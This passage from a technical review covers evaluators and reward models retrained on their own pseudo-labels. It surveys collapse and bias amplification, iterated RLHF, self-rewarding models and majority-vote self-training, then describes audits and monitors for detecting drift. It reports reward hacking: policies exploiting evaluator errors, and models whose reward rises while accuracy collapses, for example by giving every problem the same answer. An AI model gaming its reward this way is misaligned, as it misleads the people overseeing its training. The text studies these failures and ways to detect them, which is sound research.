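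In experiments with photographs of faces, retraining was stable when the ratio λ was below ½ but could diverge when λ was 1. One model stayed stable on the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10 at every ratio up to 1. Training only on generated pictures made every model diverge.

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed set of real data makes fresh data unnecessary. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which image quality or variety collapsed within a few iterations unless each round included enough fresh real images. Bertrand and colleagues reply that a fixed set can be enough if the first model is good. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a fixed set can make performance level off, but no higher than the first model's. Improving on the first model takes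 new outside information, such as fresh data or a verifier that selects among the outputs.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as failure. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define "collapse" as error that grows without limit, so a data pool that keeps the error near its initial value counts as a success. That is still a failure for an evaluator that already overrates dialogues, because it would go on overrating them.

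*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result, that mixing in synthetic data from a source that differs from the real one generally does harm unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. In the evaluator's loop, the corresponding mistake would be to take every pseudo-label from the first evaluator. With a 10% expert share, retraining would then remove 10% of the initial error in the first round and no more after that. The error keeps shrinking only if each round's pseudo-labels come from the latest evaluator.

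*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) provides the theory closest to the accumulating regime. Its analysis covers real and synthetic data that accumulate together and, unlike Hardt's, allows for finite samples. If a model trained on n real examples has an error of about n^(−p), and real data makes up a share α of each addition, the loop's error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), up to a logarithmic factor. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is again t^(−0.1), and it would improve with a larger share of real data but not with more data from the same mixture.

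Wang, Niu and Li also retrained a 125-million-parameter language model 50 times. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to nothing. With 10% real text, its output stayed varied and its predictions on held-out text kept improving. They continued training the same model on each new batch, rather than retraining on a growing pool, and argued that old data accumulates in its weights. Their text data contained no deliberate bias, so the test shows that a little real text prevents collapse but not how quickly it would correct an existing error. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) used a growing pool in which each addition was 90% generated and 10% real text, the same proportions as in the running example. According to Wang, Niu and Li's summary of such experiments, the text stayed largely coherent but became less varied.

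### When each round adds new bias

So far we have assumed that the pseudo-labels only repeat the evaluator's current error. If training also exaggerates patterns in its data, every round adds to the error, and accumulating data has the advantage of slowing that growth.

Under Taori and Hashimoto's bound, an evaluator whose training pool gains 1,000 expert labels and 9,000 logs each round can never build up more than 10δ of bias, where δ is the most bias that one round of training can add. They call a method with a small δ *consistently calibrated*. Bias here can be measured on any average property of the labels, such as the share of dialogues that receive approval.

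Suppose each round of training adds one percentage point of bias, and the evaluator starts from 10,000 unbiased labels, which stay in the training data only if everything accumulates. In our calculation, the bias approaches ten points in both the second and third columns below, but much more slowly when all the data accumulates. Bias is again lowest in the long run in the last column, because the growing number of expert labels eventually outweighs the logs.

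| Round | 10% expert labels, old logs discarded | Everything accumulated | Every round's expert labels kept, old logs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 4.1 points | 1.1 points |

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on three tasks. One used a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs. The share that the classifier labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied 50%. Accuracy improved in both cases because the pool of training data grew tenfold. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a modest increase in bias.

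The second task was to label photographs of activities such as cooking. In categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. More human labels made little difference here because the training method produced most of the bias. Since δ was about 20 points, the theoretical limit was too high to be useful.

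In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences. When it chose words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and they believe the search method lacks the calibration the theorem requires.

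Overfitting the language model made the search method more stable, because the model then reproduced more of the variety in its training data. Soft or randomly drawn pseudo-labels can give an evaluator the same benefit without overfitting. In both the theorem and the experiments, however, the model cannot change which inputs appear, so neither accounts for the policy's shift towards answers that the evaluator overrates.

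### What a fixed expert set cannot do

A fixed set of expert labels doesn't cover kinds of output that the policy discovers later. If experts instead label 1,000 randomly chosen logs each round, each common style is labelled roughly in proportion to how often it appears. Once 90% of the logs are dialogues, about 900 of the new labels will be on dialogues.

Keeping older expert labels guards against the return of scoring errors that the evaluator has already corrected. For example, if the evaluator learns to score dialogues correctly, the policy may stop writing them, and later samples would then contain none. If the old labels have been discarded, training on other outputs could raise the score for dialogues again, and the policy could return to writing them.

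A fixed set also makes its sampling error permanent. Ten fresh dialogue labels in each round would average out this error, even if the developers discarded them afterwards, because the soft pseudo-labels carry part of their influence into later rounds. With 900 dialogue logs a round, the long-run precision would equal that of about 1,800 expert labels, giving a standard error of 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the fixed set.

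Large networks can also memorise a small set of expert labels. Once a network reproduces a label exactly, training on that label no longer corrects the scores of similar answers, even though it remains in every training set. The evaluator would then agree perfectly with the expert labels while the pseudo-labels determined most of its other scores. Restarting from the original model in each round, as He and colleagues do, limits this, but the network can still memorise the same labels again.

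Finally, expert standards can change. Wang, Niu and Li prove that if the "real" data in an accumulating loop always has the same bias, the loop converges to that bias. An outdated expert set has this effect. Suppose a new medical guideline changes the approval rate for some kind of answer after 50 rounds. Ten rounds later, the evaluator would have closed the following share of the gap between the old rate and the new one:

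| Treatment of old data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fixed expert labels, new logs | 0% |
| Fresh expert labels, new logs, nothing older | 65% |
| All expert labels kept, old logs discarded | 16% |
| Everything accumulated | 2% |

Keeping every expert label is therefore a poor choice for questions on which experts have changed their minds. Developers could remove only the outdated labels, but that would lower the expert weight on those questions, so developers would need fresh labels there first.

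## What have experiments with repeated rounds found?

In experiments with several rounds of training, evaluators have usually improved as long as they kept receiving outside labels. Models that learned only from their own judgements also improved at first, but some later collapsed.

The closest match to the evaluator's loop comes from robotics. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model on a few preference labels and on a simulated robot's behaviour, which the reward model labelled itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also retrained reward models on a policy's outputs, but every comparison had an outside label. In two other experiments, language models judged their own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model score each answer out of five, and *Can Large Reasoning Models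 Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote among the model's answers. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) retrained language models on their own text, mostly without any evaluator.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Source of the data | Rounds | Stand-in for expert judgement |
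|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A program that knows the true reward, plus the evaluator | The robot policy | 10 to 200, depending on the task | The true reward |
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger reward model | The policy | 4 | The same larger reward model |
| Yuan and colleagues | People at first, then the model | The model | 2 after the human-labelled start | Human rankings, GPT-4 and the researchers |
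| Shafayat and colleagues | The model's majority vote | The model | Up to 1,200 training steps | Answer keys to contest problems |
| Wang and colleagues | None | The model | 3 on the news task | A classifier of political leaning |

### Pseudo-labels for a robot's own behaviour

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the outputs are short clips of a simulated robot trying, for instance, to open a window. The evaluator compares two clips and predicts which one a teacher would prefer. The teacher is a program that uses the task's true reward, so its preferences contain no mistakes.

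In each round, the policy trains on the evaluator's scores for 5,000 to 30,000 steps. The teacher then labels 10 to 100 new pairs of clips, and the researchers add 10 or 100 times as many unlabelled pairs from the robot's past behaviour. The evaluator gives these pairs hard pseudo-labels, with a confidence threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. The researchers also trim clips at random, assuming that a slightly shorter or shifted clip should have the same label.

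On the window-opening task, a robot trained with 400 teacher labels did as well as one trained directly on the true reward. The same method without pseudo-labels or trimming needed about 2,500 labels. The robot also did as well as one trained on the true reward in three of the other five manipulation tasks. In a separate test on a walking task, pseudo-labels helped even without trimming, and the whole method helped most when the teacher supplied only 50 or 100 labels.

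An evaluator can learn from its own hard pseudo-labels for dozens of rounds without obvious harm. One likely reason is that the teacher's labels keep at least half of the total weight, however many pseudo-labels there are. Park and colleagues average the loss over the teacher's labels and the pseudo-labels separately, then add the two averages.

The very high threshold probably matters too. Suppose the evaluator is almost certain that one kind of clip is better than another, and the teacher always disagrees. If the evaluator has a separate score for this comparison, and the teacher's labels carry a fraction *a* of the training weight for that score, retraining lowers the evaluator's confidence to about 1 − *a*. With a threshold of 0.99, the wrong pseudo-labels are excluded once *a* exceeds 1%. With the threshold of 0.8 that He and colleagues used for language reward models, *a* would have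 to exceed 20%. In the walking task, results were noticeably worse at 0.95, the lowest threshold tested.

This correction works only for comparisons that the teacher labels. Park and colleagues train three reward models together and send the teacher the pairs on which they disagree most. This uses labels efficiently, but an error shared by all three models would cause no disagreement, so the teacher might never see it.

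The published results report the robot's success, not the evaluator's agreement with the teacher. A robot that opens the window reliably must have had a fairly good evaluator for the movements it settled on. The evaluator could still have drifted on movements the policy no longer used.

### Fresh outside labels in every round

Wolf and colleagues studied iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new preference labels on the latest policy's answers, retrain the evaluator and then train the policy again. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in place of human experts. The evaluators trained on these choices had only 70 or 160 million parameters.

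The evaluator improved from round to round. In the first round, the policy's answers improved and then got much worse as it exploited the evaluator's errors. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, the larger model scored the policy's answers below zero on average. By the fourth round, average scores stayed positive even that far from the start, whichever way the researchers carried the data forward. The gains shrank over time, and most methods improved little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained in every version.

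The researchers compared training the evaluator on the newest 1,000 preference comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all the rounds so far, and on every comparison collected. Training on everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling was slightly better than using only the newest data. By the fourth round, the evaluator trained on everything had four times as many labels as the others, which probably explains much of its lead. All of these labels came from outside the evaluator, so the result supports keeping expert labels but doesn't show that keeping old pseudo-labels would help.

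Combining the evaluators was less effective than keeping all the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the evaluators so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the evaluators' weights. With 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights was little better than using the newest evaluator alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to keeping all the data.

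The way the policy restarted mattered as well:

| Start of each round's policy training | Result |
|---|---|
| The original policy | Least over-optimisation and the best scores overall |
| A blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Steady improvement, but still behind after four rounds |
| The previous round's final policy | Average scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

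When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a newer evaluator. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, since a better evaluator can reward better answers only if the policy still writes some. Blending the weights did not fix the worst runs either. Restarting from the original policy has the drawback of discarding what the policy learned in each round.

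Average scores can hide disagreement about the best answers, which matter most for training the policy. The researchers therefore compared the full distributions of scores from the evaluator and the larger model on 2,000 unseen instructions. In each of the four rounds, the distributions became more alike early in policy training, then moved apart as the policy produced kinds of answer that were not in the evaluator's training data. This happened fastest in the first round.

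Wolf and colleagues also note that the convergence theorem from performative prediction generally doesn't cover iterated RLHF, because the policy is too sensitive to the evaluator. Their evaluators still improved, at least over four rounds. But correct labels aren't always enough, as Gauthier and colleagues found with the small evaluator in their simulation.

### Models that score their own answers

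Yuan and colleagues used one language model as both policy and evaluator. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model generated the example scores, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers the same way people had.

The model then went through two rounds without new human labels. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair, as in *West-of-N*, and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring one. The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

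| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked highest | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human-labelled start | 78.7% | 41.5% | 9.9% |
| After one self-labelled round | 80.4% | 44.3% | 15.4% |
| After two self-labelled rounds | 81.7% | 43.2% | 20.4% |

The model became a better judge of answers even though neither round included examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. If so, using one model as both policy and evaluator has an advantage over using a separate evaluator, which doesn't improve when the policy does.

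The evidence for this improvement is not very strong. The test of judging contained only 541 examples, so a gain of one or two points per round could be due to chance. It also used existing answers from a public dataset, so it could have missed a decline in the model's ability to judge its own answers. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which could mean that the model had learned to overrate long answers. GPT-4 may favour long answers too. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers' preferences agreed with GPT-4's when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

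The researchers saved a version of the model every 200 steps and used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. They write that the improvement probably levels off eventually, and they leave open whether the model would learn to exploit its own scoring in a longer run.

Later work has tried to fill some of these gaps. The gains were smaller in mathematics than in most other subjects, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most such methods aim to improve the answers rather than the judge. One exception has the model judge its own judgements, but this still adds no outside information.

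*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so training makes likely answers more likely. We calculate that, with a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the current model, an ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two possible answers and the model starts by giving one of them 60% of the time, that share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This is useful if the model's most likely answer is usually the best one, but a wrong answer that started at 60% would rise by the same amounts.

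### When majority voting collapses

Shafayat and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't. This vote therefore served as the evaluator, and it changed after every training step because the model producing the answers had changed.

According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), such training makes the probability of the model's most likely answer to any one problem converge to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This can raise average accuracy while reducing accuracy on the hardest problems to zero. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy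 is 48%. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, average accuracy rises to 60%, but accuracy on those 40 problems falls from 30% to zero.

The proposition treats each problem separately. A model that trains on thousands of problems can also earn the reward by giving the same answer to all of them, and this happened in the longer runs by Shafayat and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on other contest problems. With each training set, the model at its best did about twice as well on the test as it had before training, and with two of the sets it did about as well as a model trained with the answer key.

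On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. It then collapsed, and by step 1,200 the model answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by meaningless text. Each step used 16 of the 17,398 problems, so the model had seen only about 37% to 55% of the set when accuracy peaked. On the easier MATH set, a similar collapse came only after more than two passes through the problems.

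The model's own measure of success, its reward, jumped at about the time accuracy fell, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows the same pattern in a smaller model trained on science questions. By step 846, that model was answering 0 to quite different problems and earning full reward. In one case it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. This suggests that the reward had corrupted its answers more than its reasoning.

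Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse on DAPO:

- Stopping at the right time. They held back 1% of the problems with their correct answers, and accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests.
- Taking all the labels from the starting model's votes. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as before.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse for at least three passes, even when the researchers chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed and not by the answer key.

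The success of fixed labels is consistent with the case for relabelling logs with the latest evaluator, because that case depends on expert labels, which make each new evaluator more accurate than the last. Without expert labels, a new vote adds no outside information, and updating the labels lets the model change its own target.

Easy problems may help because the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts nearly any of them. If all 32 attempts at a problem match, they earn the same reward, which gives no signal for changing the model. This would also explain why training on only 30 problems caused no collapse, since the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and then stopped learning. If so, the easy set avoids collapse partly by limiting how much the model can learn.

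A second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on the full DAPO set but not on the easy problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled, and notes that apparent gains can come from spurious rewards or from test problems that leaked into a model's earlier training. This is a reason to be cautious about gains on well-known public contests.

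Newer methods try to catch a wrong majority early. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard looks for problems where the correct answer is disappearing from the votes and intervenes before the wrong one takes over. Another method, Co-Rewarding, compares answers to related questions and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. The survey cautions that these rewards still depend on the model's own answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer to several related questions would pass an agreement test.

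### Retraining on a model's own text

Wang and colleagues removed the evaluator from most of their tests and studied how biases change when a language model trains on its predecessor's text. In one task, a model continued news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones. The researchers then raised the right-leaning share of the prompts in each round to imitate a service that attracts more of the users it serves well. In the main tests, this share followed a fixed schedule and did not depend on the model's performance.

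A classifier measured the share of continuations that leaned right on a balanced set of 1,000 articles, where an unbiased model should score about 50%. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when each round continued training the previous round's model.

| Training data after the first round | Right-leaning at the start | After three more rounds | Text quality, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
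| Real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% | 2.58 |
| The previous model's text | 55.9% | 71.4% | 2.25 |

The changing mix of prompts was the same in both rows, so most of the increase came from training on the model's own text. Real articles limited the bias even though more and more of them leaned right. This is some evidence that outside data can protect a model when its inputs change, although bias still rose by four points. Keeping the old data, including the original articles, slowed the increase in bias and the loss of quality.

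Another kind of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions in a mathematics task, shrank over the rounds. Wang and colleagues report that keeping old data helped preserve mathematical ability and also slowed the narrowing, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model got worse at easy questions. An evaluator's accuracy on common and rare kinds of output could converge in the same way.

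Repeated training on model outputs doesn't always strengthen a trait. In another experiment from 2026, researchers gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained fresh copies of the original model on the latest model's outputs. When these outputs were free-form documents, the trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and it usually faded or stayed the same. When it did strengthen, the text often became less coherent, which would make the problem easier to notice.

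The exception was a form of preference training in which each new model continued from the last one and learned to prefer that model's outputs to the original model's. Traits grew reliably under this training, but the growth almost vanished when every round restarted from the original model. Continuing from the last model without preference training did not reproduce the growth either. The preference label always marked the recent outputs as better, whatever their quality. Hard pseudo-labels similarly always mark the answer an evaluator already prefers as better, so restarting the evaluator from a fixed model in each round seems a sensible precaution.

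### What the nearest experiments leave untested

None of these experiments combines an evaluator that learns partly from its own labels (pseudo-labels), a policy trained on its scores, many rounds and an audit by human experts. Park and colleagues combined the first three, but they used a program in place of a human teacher and did not report the evaluator's accuracy. Wolf and colleagues measured the evaluator in every round but never used pseudo-labels. Pace and colleagues ran the full loop with pseudo-labels, but human labels always made up half of the training data, and they used a learned model to assess the answers that the evaluator scored highest.

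Shao and colleagues' work on mathematical proofs comes closest to having all four, but it relied on fully automated labelling for only two iterations, and errors are unusually easy to locate in mathematics.

The effect of a very small expert weight is therefore still largely theoretical. In the robot experiments, the teacher's labels had at least half of the total weight, whereas in the running example experts supply about 1% of the weight on dialogues, or 0.1% once dialogues dominate the logs. None of the experiments in the first table tracked the evaluator's accuracy separately for common and rare kinds of output, so the average agreement that Yuan and colleagues measured could have risen even if the model had become worse at judging an unusual style.

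Researchers have also done little to test the effect of disagreement among experts. The robot's teacher and the answer keys to contest problems each give one correct verdict per case, so these experiments can't measure the error that hard labels cause when experts disagree.

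## How could one tell that the evaluator's target has moved?

Only expert labels can show that an evaluator has moved away from expert judgement. Measurements based only on the evaluator's own scores can look reassuring even when those scores are badly wrong.

### Signs that look like success

High agreement between an evaluator and its own pseudo-labels mostly shows that the evaluator has learned those labels. In the earlier example with hard labels, the score for dialogues rises from 0.70 to 0.99 in one round. The evaluator then agrees almost perfectly with its labels for the logged dialogues, although experts would approve only 30% of those dialogues.

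In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward measured this kind of agreement, and it jumped as accuracy collapsed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracks how often a model's attempts at contest problems gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster when the most common answer served as the label than when the answer key did, with no matching gain in accuracy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the most common answer is wrong far more often on harder problems, so agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on those problems.

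Rising confidence is no better as evidence. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a small Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward kept rising, whether the reward was agreement with the majority answer or the model's own confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a growing gap between the majority-vote reward and the true reward as the sign that a model is exploiting its reward, but measuring that gap requires the correct answers.

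With soft pseudo-labels, a small change in scores between rounds may mean either that the error is small or that the expert labels have almost no weight. When dialogues make up 90% of the logs in the running example, their score is 0.40 too high but changes by only 0.0005 in the first round. A developer who stopped retraining once scores changed by less than 0.001 would stop after that round. With no expert labels, the score would not change at all, so the evaluator would appear to have converged even if the score was wrong.

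### Three checks

A developer can separate the possible causes by holding different parts of the loop fixed.

One check is to score a fixed set of outputs with every version of the evaluator. Since the outputs stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the evaluator. This requires no expert labels, and developers who save old versions can later add outputs in a new style and see how earlier versions score them. The check shows whether scores have moved, but not whether they have moved towards expert judgement.

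The fitted evaluator can also move when its target does not. Retraining twice on the same data with different random seeds shows how much scores vary by chance. Training a much larger evaluator on the same data can show whether limited capacity is the cause, as it largely was in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues.

Another check is to run the evaluator on a fixed, expert-labelled test set that is never used for training. Falling agreement with the expert labels shows that the evaluator has become worse at judging kinds of output it once judged well. Developers should compare the evaluator's average score with the average expert label, as well as comparing individual verdicts. The test set cannot reveal errors on styles of output that it does not contain.

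The remaining check is to have experts label a fresh random sample of the current logs. This measures the evaluator's error on what the policy writes now, but that error can grow even if the evaluator hasn't changed. Suppose a frozen evaluator overrates dialogues by 0.40 and scores ordinary answers correctly. If dialogues rise from 10% to 90% of the logs, the average score goes from 0.04 too high to 0.36 too high.

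The combination of results is therefore more informative than any one of them:

| What is happening | Frozen outputs, all past evaluators | Fixed expert test set | Fresh expert labels on logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old error persists | Scores stay the same | Agreement stays the same | Error stays the same |
| The policy exploits an unchanged evaluator | Scores stay the same | Agreement stays the same | Error grows |
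| The evaluator drifts on a familiar style | Scores move | Agreement falls | Error grows if the policy still writes that style |
| The evaluator drifts on a new style | Scores move if the set includes that style | Agreement may stay the same | Error grows |

The table assumes that expert standards have not changed. Asking the current experts to relabel part of the old test set would test that assumption.

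*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that no single measure is enough to identify the kind of change in data streams in general.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tests whether old labels still apply by using two classifiers to tell old data from new, one with the inputs alone and the other with the labels as well. If the labels make the two datasets easier to tell apart, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. If the inputs alone separate the datasets almost completely, the labels can add little, so the method reports that the datasets are "incomparable" and recommends collecting more data. The method made no errors in 40 runs on artificial streams, though it took 500 to 1,650 examples to detect a change.

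The part that uses only inputs could reveal a new style in the logs before any expert has read it. The part that uses labels needs expert labels, because with pseudo-labels it would only detect changes in the evaluator.

### Combining a small audit with many scores

Experts audit only a few of the logs, while the evaluator scores all of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the audit results with the evaluator's scores without assuming that the scores are accurate. The method starts from the average score on all the logs and subtracts the average error found in the audit.

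Suppose the evaluator's average score is 0.70 on all the logs. On a random sample that experts have audited, its average is 0.72, but the experts' average is 0.55. The corrected estimate of expert approval across all the logs is

0.70 − (0.72 − 0.55) = 0.53.

This is slightly below the experts' own 0.55 because the audited answers happened to score a little higher than the rest, so the experts probably saw slightly better answers than usual.

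If y is the expert label, n the number of audited logs and N the number of other logs, the 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

1.96 · √(σ²(h − y)/n + σ²(h)/N).

Here σ²(h − y) is the variance of the evaluator's error across logs, and σ²(h) is the variance of its scores. With 200 audited logs, 9,000 unlabelled logs, and standard deviations of 0.40 for the errors and 0.25 for the scores, the margin is 0.056, so the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.59. The expert labels alone would give a margin of 0.069, and matching the smaller margin without the scores would take about 307 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit, so adding more unlabelled logs would hardly help.

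The gain in precision depends on how well the scores distinguish one answer from another. If the evaluator gives every dialogue the same score, subtracting that score from the labels leaves their variance unchanged, so the confidence interval doesn't narrow. Scores that vary for reasons unrelated to the labels can make the interval wider than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the scores.

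The method has two requirements that the loop can easily break. The audited logs must come from the same distribution as the others, so an audit of only the most uncertain or suspicious answers would need a further correction. The evaluator must also be independent of the audit labels. Developers can still train on those labels afterwards, but they need new ones to audit the next evaluator.

When labels are too scarce to reserve some for an audit, the same labels can be used for both training and auditing, as Zrnic and Candès (2023) show in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They divide the labels into groups and use each group to test a model trained on the others. They find this works better than reserving some labels for the audit. Applying the method to the retraining loop takes extra care because a label used in round one affects the pseudo-labels for round two. To keep a group separate,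 developers would have to run the whole loop without it.

### Why a rare style needs its own sample

An error on a rare style is easy to miss in an overall average. If dialogues are 2% of the logs and the evaluator overrates them by 0.40, the error changes the overall average by 0.008, far less than the margin of 0.056. An equal and opposite error elsewhere would cancel it.

Looking at the dialogues within the same audit doesn't help much, since a random sample of 200 logs contains about four. If 30% of experts approve a typical dialogue and the evaluator scores all dialogues alike, the formula gives a margin of about 0.45 with four labels. That is wider than the error, and the formula is unreliable for such a small sample. With 100 randomly chosen dialogues, the margin is 0.09, which is small enough to detect the error clearly. A random sample of all the logs would need about 5,000 labels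 to include that many dialogues.

Developers can therefore audit each important style separately and weight the results by each style's share of the logs to get the overall average. They still have to know which styles to look for, including any that the policy has only recently started to use.

### Auditing in every round

Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. If a developer checks twelve monthly audits separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is about 46%.

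*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that controls the chance of a false alarm across all rounds combined. At each step, the monitor combines a few true labels with predicted ones to calculate a lower bound on the model's average error so far. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the model's original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

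In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without, which another model labelled. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. A monitor that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The other model's labels therefore saved about 30 true labels, a useful but modest gain. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the monitor with only true labels at 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

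Averaging over all past rounds can delay an alarm about recent drift. If the error is 0.05 for 20 rounds and then 0.15 for five, the running average is only 0.07. A developer who expects the policy to discover new styles might restart the average periodically, though this weakens the guarantee against false alarms.

### Estimating feedback from three evaluators

Successive evaluators can also show how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. In the basic model from Hardt, every change in a score is β/(1 + δ) times the change before it, so

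β = (1 + δ) · (latest change)/(previous change).

Suppose a reward model's score for some kind of output falls from 3.00 to 2.90 and then to 2.81, on a scale with no fixed limits. The second fall is 0.9 times the first, which implies a feedback strength of 0.9 if there is no penalty. If soft pseudo-labels are the only feedback, experts supply the remaining tenth of the training weight. If the falls keep shrinking by the same factor, they will total 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1.00, so the score should settle at 2.00. A developer can make this prediction after two rounds of retraining, long before the loop converges.

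This calculation predicts the score at which the loop will settle, which may not match expert judgement. In the earlier example where labels on ordinary answers also influenced the scores for dialogues, it would correctly predict that the score for dialogues settles at 0.55, even though experts would approve only 30% of them.

The estimate also fails if the coefficients change between rounds. Suppose dialogues start at 0.70, experts approve 30%, and the expert weight falls from 10% to 5% because the policy writes more dialogues. The score drops by 0.040 in the first round and 0.018 in the second. Under the estimate, the ratio of these drops, 0.45, implies an expert weight of 55% and a final score of about 0.63. This makes the correction look nearly finished when it has only slowed down.

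The ratio of successive changes can also be unreliable when the evaluator barely moves. With ten expert labels and 900 logs, the score for dialogues changes by 0.0044 and then by 0.0043. Random variation between retrained evaluators could easily be larger than either change, which would make the ratio meaningless. If the score doesn't change at all, the ratio is undefined. The method therefore works worst where expert labels are sparse.

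*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a change in one model affects the next, without waiting for the model to move, by deploying slightly altered versions of it and measuring how the resulting data differ. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, the true value was about 0.57 and the typical error of the estimate was about 0.03. However, that model had only one parameter, and the method needs an extra batch of data for every parameter. For a large evaluator, developers could perhaps alter the scores it gives to a few chosen styles instead, but each alteration would still require training another copy of the policy.

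Gao and colleagues also show that errors inherited from earlier rounds affect the uncertainty of later ones. In the same simulation, intervals meant to contain the correct value for that round 95% of the time did so only 88.8% of the time when they ignored these errors. With weak feedback, ignoring inherited errors made almost no difference, including in a test where a language model's answers trained the system that chose how the model would answer.

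### Detecting performative drift in a data stream

Gower-Winter and colleagues use a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection to test by experiment whether a model is influencing its data. Ordinary drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change.

One method for detecting performative drift divides the range of one input feature into blocks and assigns the predictions "0" and "1" to alternate blocks. It swaps the predictions after a fixed number of examples, 1,000 by default. If predicting a class attracts more examples of that class, the class should become more common in the blocks where it is predicted. The method compares the first and last 100 examples of each period between swaps, and tests whether correctly and incorrectly predicted examples changed differently.

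The method needs true labels to separate those groups. At the default settings, a stream of 100,000 examples contains 100 periods, so the comparison uses 20,000 labelled examples. Some predictions must also be deliberately wrong. In the evaluator's loop, developers would have to train the policy on scores they know to be false.

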